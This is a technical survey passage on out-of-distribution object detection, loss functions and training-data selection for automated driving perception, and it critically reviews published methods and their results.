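$$w\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{1-w}{K}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is one for the correct class and zero for the others. The weight $w$ is one for an unaltered image and falls to zero at the edge of the permitted neighbourhood. With ten classes and $w = 0.5$, the target is 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each of the others. At the edge, every class has a target of 0.1.

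A confidence loss gives up on labelling heavily altered images correctly and instead tries to flag failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The model no longer has to keep the same label for all images close to the original, the requirement that gives adversarial training its drawbacks. But the vehicle needs a fallback for every attacked image, including those that an adversarially trained model would have classified correctly. An attacker who only wants to stop the car can also exploit the low confidence.

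A tester should search for altered images that the model misclassifies with confidence above the threshold in use, and report how often the search succeeds. Accuracy under attack, the usual measure for adversarial training, is unsuitable here because it counts a wrong prediction as a failure even if it was rejected for low confidence. The test should also record how many unaltered images fall below the threshold, because a model that gives every image low confidence would otherwise pass.

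## Confidence losses in object detectors and segmentation models

Most experiments with confidence losses used classifiers, which output a class for every image. Vehicles mainly need object detectors and segmentation models. A detector also has to find the objects, and when it misses one, there is no box whose low confidence could trigger a fallback. Lowering a detector's confidence can therefore cause harm that it couldn't cause in a classifier.

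### How a detector discards boxes

A typical detector generates about 1,000 candidate boxes for an image, each with a score for every known class. It deletes boxes whose highest score is below a threshold and usually also removes near-duplicates of higher-scoring boxes. The tracker and planner receive only the remaining boxes. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best mAP on familiar test images, so unfamiliar objects don't affect the choice.

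Ordinary training also teaches a detector to ignore unknown objects, because annotators label only the known classes and training treats everything else as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, measured this effect with a detector that had an extra class for unknown objects. Its average precision on real unknown objects in web photographs was 25.8% when they removed 2,741 artificial unknown objects from the training images, and 20.0% when they left those objects in without labels.

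### When low confidence hides an object

Suppose a sofa is lying on the road, and the detector has classes only for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It normally discards boxes that score below 0.5.

| Detector | Scores for the sofa | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Car 0.70 | A "car", so the vehicle brakes |
| Confidence loss | Car 0.20 | Nothing |
| Confidence loss, with a second threshold at 0.10 | Car 0.20 | An unknown object |
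| Extra "unknown object" class | Car 0.15, unknown 0.65 | An unknown object |

The ordinary detector mislabels the sofa in the road but still reports an obstacle. Training with the confidence loss removes the false label, which was the detector's only indication that something was there.

A fallback can recognise an uncertain classifier by its equal probabilities for all classes. Many detectors instead score each class separately between 0 and 1. Low scores for every class are also the correct output for an empty stretch of road, so a fallback can't tell from them whether the detector is uncertain or the road is empty.

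The usual metrics can make this harm look like an improvement. For example, an ordinary detector might box 40 of 100 unfamiliar objects under known labels and miss the other 60. If a confidence loss pushes 30 of those boxes below the threshold, the detector mislabels only 10 objects but misses 90. The silent failure rate doesn't change, because it counts both confident false labels and missing boxes. But the result is worse for a planner that would have braked for an object mislabeled as a car, because it may no longer receive a box for that object.

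A second, lower threshold can turn the 30 suppressed boxes into flagged failures. This works only if unfamiliar objects still score higher than shadows and bare road; otherwise, shadows and road will cause false alarms. An "unknown object" class avoids the conflict more directly, because training rewards the detector for boxing the sofa. A developer can also use the ordinary score to decide whether to keep each box and a separate score to judge whether the object is familiar. This preserves existing boxes but can't recover objects the detector never boxed.

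A second sensing path, such as lidar, can detect obstacles that the camera detector misses. Lidar measures the distance to a sofa on the road even if no model can classify it, so software can look for points above the road surface and report an obstacle without a class. The vehicle then has to act on that report even when the camera detector has found nothing. If the fusion software requires both sensors to agree, the system will still miss the sofa whenever the camera detector does. Small or distant objects are also harder for lidar to detect because they return few points.

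### Margin entropy loss for airborne objects

Blei, Jourdan and Gählert (2022), in *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection*, used two thresholds in a detector meant to help drones avoid other aircraft. Boxes with low confidence count as background, those with high confidence as known objects, and those in between as unfamiliar objects. To make this middle band useful, they added a margin entropy loss to YOLOX, a fast one-stage detector. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes:

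$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\log p_k(x), \qquad L_{\text{me}} = \max\big(m + \bar H_{\text{known}} - \bar H_{\text{unfamiliar}},\, 0\big)$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy over a group of objects and $m$ is the required margin. If $m$ is 0.5 and the averages are 0.2 for known objects and 0.4 for unfamiliar ones, the loss is 0.3. If the known average stays at 0.2, the loss reaches zero once the unfamiliar average rises to 0.7. Unlike outlier exposure, this loss then stops pushing predictions towards equal probabilities.

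The training data contained 12,247 real airborne objects and 692 rendered unfamiliar ones, made from five 3D models and merged into real images. The validation data contained 3,998 real objects and 332 rendered ones from three other 3D models. Blei and colleagues extended the usual confusion matrix with a row and column for unfamiliar objects:

| Detector's decision | Actually background | Actually unfamiliar | Actually known |
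|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Correct | Missed unfamiliar object | Missed known object |
| Unfamiliar | False alarm | Correct flag | Needless flag |
| Known | False alarm | False label | Correct |

They computed two scores from it. Background separability is the number of correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags, missed unfamiliar objects and background regions flagged as unfamiliar. Foreground separability replaces these two errors with false labels and needless flags. Overall separability is the harmonic mean of the two.

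Overall separability rose by 129%, from about 0.21 to 0.49. Foreground separability rose from 0.184 to 0.556, which means the number of false labels and needless flags per 100 correct flags fell from about 443 to 80. Background separability was only 0.431 with the new loss, which means about 132 missed unfamiliar objects and false alarms per 100 correct flags. Telling an unfamiliar object from background remained the harder task, and an object mistaken for background goes undetected.

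The scores don't show whether misses or false alarms fell, because each score combines two types of error and the published results don't include the counts for each. The mAP on known objects improved from 0.375 to 0.416, so the loss didn't reduce ordinary detection quality. But the unfamiliar objects in both training and validation were computer renderings. The network may have learned partly to recognise rendered surfaces, which would not help with a real hot-air balloon of unusual shape.

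### VOS and STUD on driving images

Collecting labelled unfamiliar objects for every scene is expensive. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, create artificial ones from the detector's own features, the numbers it computes for each object just before the class scores. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) has four steps:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the features of each known class, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance.
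2. Draw random feature vectors from each distribution and keep only very unlikely ones, which lie at the edge of the class.
3. Compute the energy $E = -\log\sum_k w_k e^{f_k}$ for real objects and virtual outliers, where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $w_k$ is a learned weight. The energy is low when at least one class score is high.
4. Train a small network $\phi$ to separate the two groups by their energy, and adjust the detector at the same time.

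The loss in the last step is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

where $v$ is a virtual outlier and $x$ a known object. The loss is small when $\phi$ is strongly positive for outliers and strongly negative for known objects. The detector still decides which boxes to keep by their ordinary scores, and the energy then determines which of them to flag.

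STUD (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*) is a related method that takes its outliers from video. It starts from a known object in one frame and looks in three nearby frames for candidate objects with medium energy. It then averages the candidates' features, giving more weight to candidates least like the known object. This average, which may include parts of billboards, street lights or trees, serves as the outlier in a loss similar to that of VOS.

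Both methods used Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, trained on the BDD100K driving dataset. The baseline in the table uses the energy score without the extra training loss. COCO and OpenImages contain everyday photographs, while nuImages contains road scenes.

| Method and unfamiliar images | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, with the loss | mAP on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, COCO | 60.1% | 44.3% | 31.2 to 31.3 |
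| VOS, OpenImages | 55.0% | 35.5% | 31.2 to 31.3 |
| STUD, COCO | 78.4% | 52.2% | 31.0 to 30.5 |
| STUD, nuImages | 86.0% | 77.6% | 31.0 to 30.5 |

The two baselines differ by 18 points on COCO, so the test conditions must have differed and the table can't show which method is better. STUD's result on road scenes is the most relevant to driving but also the weakest, because it still classifies more than three quarters of detections of unfamiliar objects as known objects.

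These figures show better separation of known and unfamiliar boxes, but they don't cover objects the detector failed to box. Montoya and colleagues found that the plain BDD100K detector produced no box for 59% of the OpenImages test images, so the published scores for that set came from the other 41%. With VOS, the share without a box was 54%. The researchers also found people in the supposedly unfamiliar images, so the test could count a correct pedestrian detection as an error.

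They removed those images and compared the remaining boxes with labelled unfamiliar objects. The table shows their COCO results for the driving detector and for one trained on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The unfamiliar objects in the Pascal test resemble classes the detector was trained on; zebras, for example, resemble horses. The last row of each group is derived from the two rows above it.

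| Detector and result | Plain, energy score | VOS |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving detector** | | |
| AUROC | 0.724 | 0.848 |
| Unfamiliar objects flagged | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Unfamiliar objects given a known label | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Unfamiliar objects without a matching box | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| **Pascal detector, similar objects** | | |
| AUROC | 0.865 | 0.900 |
| Unfamiliar objects flagged | 24.8% | 24.6% |
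| Unfamiliar objects given a known label | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| Unfamiliar objects without a matching box | 59.2% | 54.9% |

For the driving detector, VOS greatly improved the AUROC but barely reduced misses. False alarms hardly changed either. The share of flagged boxes that matched a labelled unfamiliar object rose only from 23% to 27%, although some of the unmatched boxes may have contained real, unlabelled objects. COCO photographs look unlike road scenes, so the 93.5% is not an estimate of the miss rate on a road.

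On Pascal, VOS had a different side effect. It drew boxes around more of the unfamiliar objects but gave the additional ones known labels, so false labels increased while the AUROC improved. For a planner, a zebra labeled "horse" may still be better than an undetected zebra.

### Training an "unknown object" class

A detector can recover missed objects only if its training includes boxes for them. SynOE-OD, the method by Ilyas and colleagues, supplies such boxes with artificial objects in street scenes:

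1. ChatGPT lists 90 things that are unusual on a street, such as a penguin, a sofa or a cardboard box.
2. An image generator paints them over known objects or onto free road.
3. A second detector, Grounding DINO, which can search for any object named in words, checks what the generator produced and draws a tight box around it. If the generator has painted another car instead of a penguin, the original image region and label return.
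4. An existing detector continues its training on these images, with one extra class for all unknown objects.

The test used real unfamiliar objects from three road datasets. Each cell gives the number of objects found, followed by the number of false boxes.

| Test set | Objects | Plain detector | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
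| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

SynOE-OD reduced missed objects from 415 to 83 on RoadObstacle and from 1,375 to 683 on LostAndFound, but misses rose slightly on RoadAnomaly, from 286 to 312. The two reductions are much stronger evidence of fewer misses than the FPR95 figures for VOS and STUD.

The effect on false alarms is less clear. On RoadObstacle, false boxes more than tripled, and about half of all "unknown object" boxes contained no labelled unknown object. False boxes fell on the other two sets, but the fall is hard to interpret because the test treated every box from the plain detector as an "unknown object" box, so a correctly detected car probably counted as a false box. A developer would need to know the false alarm rate per kilometre on ordinary roads before deciding whether a car could brake for "unknown object" boxes.

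The plain detector found 142 objects on RoadObstacle by boxing them under known labels, as with the sofa in the example. VOS found only 16, which looks like the suppression problem. But the description of the test is unclear about whether a VOS box with a known label counted as a find. If only flagged boxes counted, VOS may have boxed many more objects. The comparison by Montoya and colleagues suggests the opposite of suppression, since VOS left fewer images without boxes. Together, the two tests don't establish that VOS suppresses objects.

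The extra class reduced average precision on known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%, with a drop of 3.5 points for bicycles and 0.9 for pedestrians. Part of the loss came from painting over known objects, which removed more than a third of the bicycle labels but no pedestrian labels. A quarter of the artificial objects gave most of the benefit. They raised average precision on RoadObstacle from 12.0% to 46.4%, compared with 48.7% for the full set, and lowered it on known classes by only 0.4 points.

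Longer training also improved detection of known objects but worsened detection of unknown ones. Between the first and fourth pass through the data, average precision rose from about 34% to 41% on known classes but fell from 36.1% to 27.5% on LostAndFound. A team that chose the final model by its mAP on known classes would therefore get a worse detector of unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues also used the three road datasets to compare training settings, so performance may be somewhat worse on a new road than their results suggest.

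Accurate boxes mattered more than the exact list of objects. Without the tighter boxes from Grounding DINO, average precision on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. Twenty of the 90 listed object types also appeared in the test sets, but removing them from training lowered this detector's score by at most 1.5 points. The detector still did poorly on small objects, with an average precision of 3.7% on RoadAnomaly compared with 60.9% for large ones, which could leave little room to brake for a distant obstacle.

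An extra class apparently works when the training examples have accurate locations. In Du and colleagues' STUD experiments, replacing the energy loss with an extra class raised FPR95 on COCO from 52.2% to 84.3%. But the outliers in those experiments were mixtures of feature vectors without boxes of their own, so the extra class could affect only how the detector labelled an object, not whether it located the object. SynOE-OD trains the detector to locate and label visible objects, and its test counts the objects found.

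Artificial images alone are not enough to reduce misses. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?*, also paint unusual objects into scenes, but they use the resulting images to train a small add-on classifier that sorts the detector's existing boxes into known and unknown. Their method, SyncOOD, improves FPR95. Because the detector itself does not change, mAP on known objects stays the same, and any object that had no box before still has none.

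### Unfamiliar objects in segmentation models

A detector can miss an unfamiliar object by not drawing a box around it. A segmentation model labels every pixel, but it can still miss the object by labeling its pixels "road" with high confidence. A confidence loss therefore suits segmentation models better than detectors, because low confidence on those pixels is still available to the rest of the system.

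The software still has to turn uncertain pixels into objects. UGainS, which does this, had an average precision of 8.1% on RoadObstacle in the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, while Grounding DINO reached 48.5% without any training on outliers. A high average precision requires accurate object outlines, but a planner may only need to know that part of its path is not clear road, so warnings from UGainS could still be useful.

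Mohan, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, trained one model both to label known classes and to outline individual unfamiliar objects. They pasted objects such as cats and desks into two driving datasets, scaled them according to distance and blended their colours with the scene. The test objects differed from the training objects, so a model could not succeed by memorising them, but it could still benefit from traces of pasting that both sets share.

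Their network, PoDS, first learns the known classes. It then keeps those weights fixed while additional parts learn to recognise unfamiliar objects, which protects the original model from the extra training. Mohan and colleagues measure the result with

$$\text{POD-Q} = \sqrt{PQ_{\text{in}} \times PQ_{\text{out}}}$$

where $PQ$ is panoptic quality, a score that combines the accuracy of outlines with penalties for missed and false segments. A model that scores 60 on known classes and 15 on unfamiliar objects gets 30, well below the ordinary average of 37.5.

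PoDS substantially outperformed all the baselines. The baseline most similar to outlier exposure was Meta-OOD, which uses a loss that raises entropy on unfamiliar objects. The POD-Q score combines misses, false alarms and outline accuracy, so which of them improved can't be determined from a higher value. Still, the result suggests that separate network parts for unfamiliar objects can achieve a better balance than an entropy loss alone.

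### Worst-case search in detector training

VOS, STUD, SynOE-OD, SyncOOD and the airborne detector train on sampled, rendered or painted outliers, and none of their losses includes a worst-case search. This makes them closer to outlier exposure than to ACET.

Some earlier work comes closer. Liu and colleagues mention a detection method that creates outliers by adding adversarial noise to images, and Mohan and colleagues mention a similar method for segmentation. Both use the noise to create a substitute for an unfamiliar object, whereas ACET starts with an unfamiliar image. Liu and colleagues criticize adversarial examples for representing a limited variety of objects.

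Applying ACET's search directly to a detector could make the suppression problem worse. The search would find the altered sofa with the highest "car" score, and training would lower that score until the box disappeared. If the detector had an "unknown object" class, a developer could instead search for the alteration that most reduces the "unknown" score and train the detector to keep the box. This training would target missed objects, but results from classifiers suggest it would mainly help against deliberate manipulation.

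### A loss that targets missed pedestrians

In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) address missed detections directly by giving more weight to pedestrians the car could soon hit. They try to raise the detector's confidence in known objects, which is the opposite of what a confidence loss does.

Their starting point is the focal loss, which many detectors use to reduce the influence of easy examples:

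$$FL(p) = -\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class, $\alpha$ is a constant weight and $\gamma$ is usually 2. The safety-adapted version replaces the exponent $\gamma$ with $\gamma - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ ranges from 0 for a harmless situation to 1 for the most critical one. Two thirds of $\kappa$ depends on the earliest time at which the car and the pedestrian could collide, given all the movements each could make, and the remaining third depends on distance.

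The change multiplies the original loss by $1/(1-p)^{\kappa}$. For a pedestrian with $\kappa = 1$, the factor is 10 at $p = 0.9$ and 2.5 at $p = 0.6$, but only 1.1 at $p = 0.1$. Training therefore keeps improving the model on pedestrians it partly recognises, but gives little extra weight to those it misses almost completely.

Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss on nuScenes with two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. They classed pedestrians less than 20 metres away as "critical" if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds, and as "potentially critical" if a collision would take longer.

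| Result | RetinaNet, focal loss | RetinaNet, adapted loss | FCOS, focal loss | FCOS, adapted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, critical | 88.1% | 90.6% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall, potentially critical | 79.0% | 80.3% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Recall, non-critical | 44.1% | 43.3% | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| Precision, all pedestrians | 78.2% | 77.8% | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Both detectors missed fewer critical pedestrians, but there were only 159 in that group. RetinaNet missed about 15 of them instead of 19, and FCOS about 8 instead of 13. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. Recall was slightly lower for non-critical pedestrians, who are far more numerous, so both detectors probably missed more pedestrians overall.

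Setting $\gamma$ to 1 for every object did not consistently help. It raised critical recall to 89.9% for RetinaNet but reduced it to 83.0% for FCOS. Using distance alone to calculate $\kappa$ gave the same critical recall as the full method but lowered precision from 77.8% to 72.1% for RetinaNet and from 32.2% to 29.1% for FCOS. The collision estimate may therefore help limit false alarms.

The overall precision figures show no large increase in false alarms with the full method, but they don't distinguish false pedestrians directly in front of the car, where they could cause phantom braking, from those far away at the roadside. Lyssenko and colleagues couldn't separate these cases because a false box has no true position from which to calculate the danger, and they left the problem to future work.

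## Criteria for selecting training data

Data selection can add objects that the training set lacks, whereas a loss function can only change how much each labelled object counts. If a dataset contains six wheelchair users at night, extra weight makes the model fit those six more closely but may do little to improve its performance on others.

### The selection procedure

1. Write down the operating conditions and the variations that the data should contain, such as weather, road types, kinds of object and camera positions.
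2. Count how often each variation occurs in the existing data.
3. Score the unlabelled recordings by one or more criteria.
4. Pick a batch of high-scoring recordings that isn't full of near-duplicates.
5. Have annotators label the batch.
6. Retrain the model on the enlarged training set.
7. Examine the new model's errors, revise the list of conditions and start again.

The first two steps follow the Bosch proposal for data acquisition. Steps 3 to 6 form an active learning loop when the scores come from the current model's uncertainty. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi et al., 2020) describes a production system of this kind at NVIDIA.

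For the last step, Willers and colleagues recommend examining uncertain outputs as well as wrong ones, because the model may have been right by luck. They also warn against splitting consecutive frames of one video between the training and test data, and suggest recording test data on different days and in different places. A team that looks for errors in its test set and then trains on similar recordings will overestimate its progress, so it needs a separate set of recordings for step 7.

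| Criterion | Recordings it selects | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Those that fill gaps in the list of conditions | The team knows which conditions matter |
| Uncertainty | Those on which the model is unsure or several models disagree | The model's errors mostly come with low confidence |
| Diversity | Those unlike one another | The recordings contain many near-duplicates |
| Rarity | Those with unusual objects or situations | Average performance is good, but unusual cases fail |
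| Similarity to known failures | Those that resemble an observed error | The error recurs and has an identifiable cause |

### Coverage of specified conditions

Selecting data for coverage doesn't require a trained model, so a team can do it from the first day, but the number of combinations is a problem. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of light, five road types and six object classes make 360 combinations. Collecting 100 examples of each would require 36,000 labelled objects, many of them in situations that the fleet rarely encounters. Covering pairs of factors is more realistic. For instance, six object classes and three kinds of light make only 18 combinations.

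Counting how often conditions occur can also add to the list of rare ones. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a driving dataset whose creators first filtered for bad weather, road closures, construction zones and accidents. They then classed night driving as rare because 88% of their scenarios took place by day, and added overtaking and lane changes because these were also infrequent. Such counts depend on when and where the fleet drove, so a condition can be rare in the recordings but common in the operational design domain (ODD).

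A list of conditions omits whatever nobody anticipated, as such lists once omitted electric scooters. Willers and colleagues conclude that a team can find unknown problems only by chance, and they recommend testing on random recordings. The same argument supports choosing a small part of every training batch at random.

### Model uncertainty

Entropy, which the margin entropy loss used to separate known from unfamiliar objects, can also rank unlabelled images. For a detector that gives a separate probability $p$ for each class at each position in the image, it is

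$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with the natural logarithm). Haussmann and colleagues print this formula without its minus sign, so anyone who uses it as printed will give the highest rank to the images on which the model is most certain.

High entropy can mean that the model lacks training examples, or that nobody could tell what the image shows. An ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, helps to distinguish the two. If $p_e$ is the probability from model $e$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all $E$ models, the mutual information is

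$$MI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} H(p_e)$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is large only when the models are individually confident but their predictions differ.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
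| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The entropy of the models' average prediction doesn't distinguish the first two rows. Mutual information selects only the second, where one of the models must be badly wrong and a label will show which. The first row could represent a grey smudge in fog that an annotator couldn't identify either.

Ensembles don't reliably achieve this separation in practice, because separately trained models also disagree about objects that are hard to make out. For detectors that estimate 3D positions from a single camera, *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) reports that selecting by uncertainty tends to pick the farthest objects in the scene, and its method selects for diversity instead.

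Ensembles also require a lot of computation, because every model has to process every unlabelled image. Zhang and Gong (2026) compare the computation required by common methods in *Distance to Class Prototypes*. Entropy takes one pass through the network per image, their ensemble baseline takes three, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with parts of the network randomly switched off, takes 25 to 50. NVIDIA once applied an ensemble of eight models to two million night images, which required 16 million passes before labelling.

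### From object scores to image scores

Annotators usually label whole images, so a team has to combine the scores of many objects into one score per image. For example, image A might contain one object with a probability of 0.5 and nine with 0.99 each, while image B contains thirty with 0.9 each.

| Image score | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Sum over boxes | 1.20 | 9.75 |
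| Average over boxes | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Image A contains the only object about which the detector is undecided, but only the highest value ranks it first. The sum favours crowded images, and in the average, nine easy objects dilute the effect of the doubtful one. However, Haussmann and colleagues point out that when the highest value is used, a single odd patch can determine the score of the whole image.

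Selecting crowded images raises annotation costs because each extra object needs a box. In NVIDIA's comparison, the images selected by summed box entropy contained 7.1 million boxes in total, compared with 3.7 million for random selection. A fair comparison of two criteria should therefore give both the same number of boxes or the same annotation time, not the same number of images.

### Objects missed with confidence

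The last row of the mutual information table is the most worrying for safety. If both models give a pedestrian a probability of 0.05, they agree, and the score is the same as for an empty stretch of road, so neither entropy nor mutual information will select the image for annotation.

Many methods make this worse by scoring only the final boxes. According to *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2022), the confidence threshold and the removal of duplicate boxes influence which images a method selects, because they determine which uncertain predictions remain. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61, close to the maximum, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 discards the box and its score. Haussmann and colleagues also compute scores on the detector's full map of probabilities, before it forms any boxes,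 which keeps such weak responses but doesn't help with a pedestrian at 0.01, where the entropy is only 0.06.

A second model can expose some confident errors. In *Generative Verification*, Zhang and Gong (2026) crop each predicted box and pass it to a separate network, which predicts the label ten times with different random noise and without access to the detector's confidence. Objects for which none of the ten predictions matches the detector's label go to the top of the ranking, ordered from highest to lowest detector confidence. Confident predictions usually get low priority in data selection.

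The method finds false labels, badly placed boxes and boxes around nothing, but it can't find missed objects, because without a box there is no crop to check. Zhang and Gong name this as a limitation. The second network learns from the same labelled images as the detector, so it may share some of the detector's errors. To find a missed object, a team needs evidence from outside the camera detector, such as an obstacle that appears in lidar data where the detector drew no box.

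### Diversity

A camera running at ten frames per second records 200 nearly identical images during 20 seconds at a red light. If one of them has a high uncertainty score, its neighbours probably do too. A team that selects images by score alone can therefore spend much of its budget on images of one junction.

Haussmann and colleagues therefore convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. They then multiply the image's uncertainty score $s(x)$ by $d_{\min}(x)$, its distance to the nearest image already picked, and use the product in two ways.

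The first, k-means++, comes from a method for choosing starting points in cluster analysis. It picks one image at random and draws each further image with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{s(x)\,d_{\min}(x)}{\sum_{x'} s(x')\,d_{\min}(x')}$$

The second is a core-set, a subset chosen so that every recording lies close to at least one member. Finding the best such subset is impractical for a large collection, so the usual algorithm adds one image at a time and always takes the one with the largest product:

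$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x\; s(x)\,d_{\min}(x)$$

Suppose the algorithm has just picked a frame, and two candidates remain. The next frame of the same video has an uncertainty score of 0.49 and a distance of 0.1, which multiply to 0.049. A frame from another street has a score of 0.30 and a distance of 2, which multiply to 0.6. The core-set algorithm picks the frame from the other street, and k-means++ picks it with 92% probability. Ranking by uncertainty alone would pick the near-duplicate.

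If all scores are equal, both methods select for diversity alone. The core-set algorithm is then designed to select the most unusual images, including any from a dirty or failing camera. Haussmann and colleagues compute the embedding by averaging features over the whole image, so a distant pedestrian probably changes it very little, and two frames that differ only in that pedestrian look like duplicates.

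Selecting data for both uncertainty and diversity is now close to standard, as Zhang and Gong note in their paper on class prototypes. Mittal, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, found that the best method depends on how repetitive the recordings are, the labelling budget, and whether training also uses the unlabelled images. Driving data are often highly repetitive, which favours diversity. But *Evaluating the effect of data augmentation and BALD heuristics on distillation* (2023) cites a study in which the advantage of diversity over uncertainty largely disappeared once training used artificially altered copies of the images.

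### Rarity

A diversity criterion spreads a batch over the whole range of recordings, while a rarity criterion concentrates on the parts of that range with few examples. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a rarity criterion developed at Waymo, the robotaxi company, to find unusual members of a known class, such as oddly shaped trucks within the class "vehicle". Class counts can't identify these trucks, because they have the same label as ordinary ones.

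Their method takes the features of each detected object from a lidar detector and compresses them. It then trains a normalising flow, a network that estimates how densely the training examples occupy each part of the feature space. The rarity of object $i$ with features $x_i$ is

$$r_i = -\log p(x_i)$$

so an object in a thinly populated region gets a high score. Annotators label the whole track of each selected object, meaning its boxes in all frames, and an automatic labeller handles everything else in the scene. This avoids paying for thirty ordinary cars to get one unusual trailer.

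Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. More examples can help a model recognise a rare object but do little for a car that is almost entirely hidden. To test the distinction, Jiang and colleagues also scored objects by how much five detectors disagreed, then removed the hard ones by keeping only objects less than 50 metres away with more than 200 lidar points. The table shows how many of the 1,268 tracks chosen by each method were vehicles longer than seven metres, their stand-in for rare objects.

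| Selection method | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Rarity score | 30.6% |
| Rarity score, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

The filter nearly doubled the share for the disagreement method, so close to half of that method's budget had presumably been going to objects that were hard to measure. But a 50-metre limit removes every object at 51 metres, which was the stopping distance at 30 miles per hour on wet asphalt in the earlier example. A team would have to set the limit from the vehicle's speed range. Vehicle length is also a narrow test, since it doesn't show whether the method finds unusual pedestrians.

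Jiang and colleagues found flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer among the rarest labelled objects, but also some wrongly labelled boxes. Labelling mistakes are rare too, so someone has to check the objects ranked rarest before training on them. The rarity score requires a detection, so it too leaves out objects the detector misses.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measure rarity from text descriptions instead. A language model lists the elements of each scene, and each element $e$ gets a score borrowed from document search:

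$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a collection of 200,000 images, an element that appears in 20 scores about 9.2, and one that appears in half scores 0.69.

Adding up these scores would again favour crowded scenes, because fifteen common objects together score 10.4. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply the sum by

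$$\frac{k+1}{k\,(1-b+b\,n/\bar n)+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of objects in the image, $\bar n$ is the average number, and $k$ and $b$ set the strength of the correction. With $k = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, an image with the average number of objects keeps its score, while one with three times as many keeps 53% of it. If the average is five objects, the fifteen common ones drop to 5.5, well below the 12.0 for an image with one rare object and four common ones.

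Mao and colleagues used the ranking mainly to build a test set, selecting 1,000 images by hand from about 2,500 top-ranked ones. The same score could rank recordings for training, but only if the descriptions mention the rare object.

### Similarity to known failures

A team that has already seen a failure can search for more recordings like it. Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, has automated this search in a tool called Meteor, according to CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site. In the article's example, the system has failed to detect an object on the road. Meteor generates a hypothesis about the cause, such as that the model misses low, small objects that blend into the road surface. It turns the hypothesis into a search query, retrieves similar scenes from the fleet's recordings and checks whether the system fails on them too. It selects examples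 for training only if the failure recurs.

The check matters because a single failure has many possible explanations. A missed cardboard box might have been too flat, too far away or in shadow, and a team that guesses wrong will pay for labels that don't help. Mobileye intends the tool for recurring failures, since one-off events offer little to learn from. When a cause has too few real examples, a companion tool called Genario generates artificial scenes with different weather, light and obstacle positions. Willers and colleagues caution that artificial images can look realistic to people but still differ from real ones at the pixel level.

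Selecting by error alone has the same weakness as selecting by uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues tried a method that used the true labels to pick the tracks on which the model was wrong or unsure. Even with these labels, which most teams don't yet have when they select data, the method mainly found difficult cases that didn't improve the model.

### How developers mine rare scenes

Developers now combine several of these criteria to search driving logs. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes models called Critics that scan the company's logs for interesting or problematic driving. RefAV, a method described in *SMc2f* (2026), translates a plain-language request into a short program that searches the logs.

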